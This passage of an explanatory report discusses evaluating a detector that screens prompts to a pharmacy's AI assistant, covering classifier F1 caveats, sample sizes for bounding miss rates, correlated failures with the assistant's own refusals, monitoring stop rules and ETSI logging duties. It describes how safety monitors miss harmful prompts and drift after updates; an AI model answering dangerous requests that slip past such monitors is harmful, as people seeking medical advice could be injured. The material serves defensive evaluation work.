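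After the updates, the classifier's median F1 on ordinary prompts was 85%. This is limited reassurance, because a classifier that blocked all 954 of them would score 80% if unsafe is the positive class. Each update also changes the activations, but the published procedure doesn't mention recalibration or a human check. A safer version would have a person decide whether each flagged prompt is an attack, a harmless new prompt to add to the reference set, or neither.

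### Evidence for use where mistakes are costly

Where a miss could injure someone, the operator should first decide how many harmful prompts may get through. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant receives 10 million messages a year, and one in 10,000 seeks dangerous advice. If the pharmacy accepts at most five unsafe answers a year from these 1,000 messages, the detector can miss at most 0.5% of them. By the rule of three, the operator can show this with 95% confidence by testing about 600 independent harmful prompts without a miss. The test needs more prompts if it finds any misses or if harmful messages are more common.

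| Share of messages that are harmful | Highest acceptable miss rate | Test prompts needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 60 | 95 | 126 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 12,600 |

These numbers apply to each kind of harm that has to meet the target separately. Rewordings of one request don't count as independent prompts.

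No detector described so far comes near a 0.5% miss rate on unfamiliar harm, so the pharmacy has to test the whole system, including the assistant's own refusals. Multiplying the two failure rates would be a mistake, because the failures may not be independent. If the detector misses 40% of harmful prompts and the assistant would answer 1% of all harmful prompts, the combined rate is 0.4% if the failures are independent, but 1%, twice the target, if the detector misses every prompt the assistant would answer.

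The operator also needs a written rule for when to stop relying on the detector. For example, the pharmacy could run 600 new harmful prompts through the system every month and stop the service if three or more get through. This rule would wrongly stop the service in about 2% of months if the true miss rate were 0.1%, and would stop it in about 94% of months if the rate were 1%.

If false alarms have risen too far, the pharmacy can switch off automatic refusals and send flagged messages to reviewers while it recalibrates. If misses have risen, switching off the detector would let more harm through, so the pharmacy has to replace the assistant with something safer, such as a fixed menu or a pharmacist. It should do the same when scores stop arriving or when someone has updated the model without recalibrating.

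ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions and to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. It recommends analysing the logs for anomalies and monitoring performance over time. But it does not specify a detection method or a maximum miss rate, so the operator has to choose and justify both.
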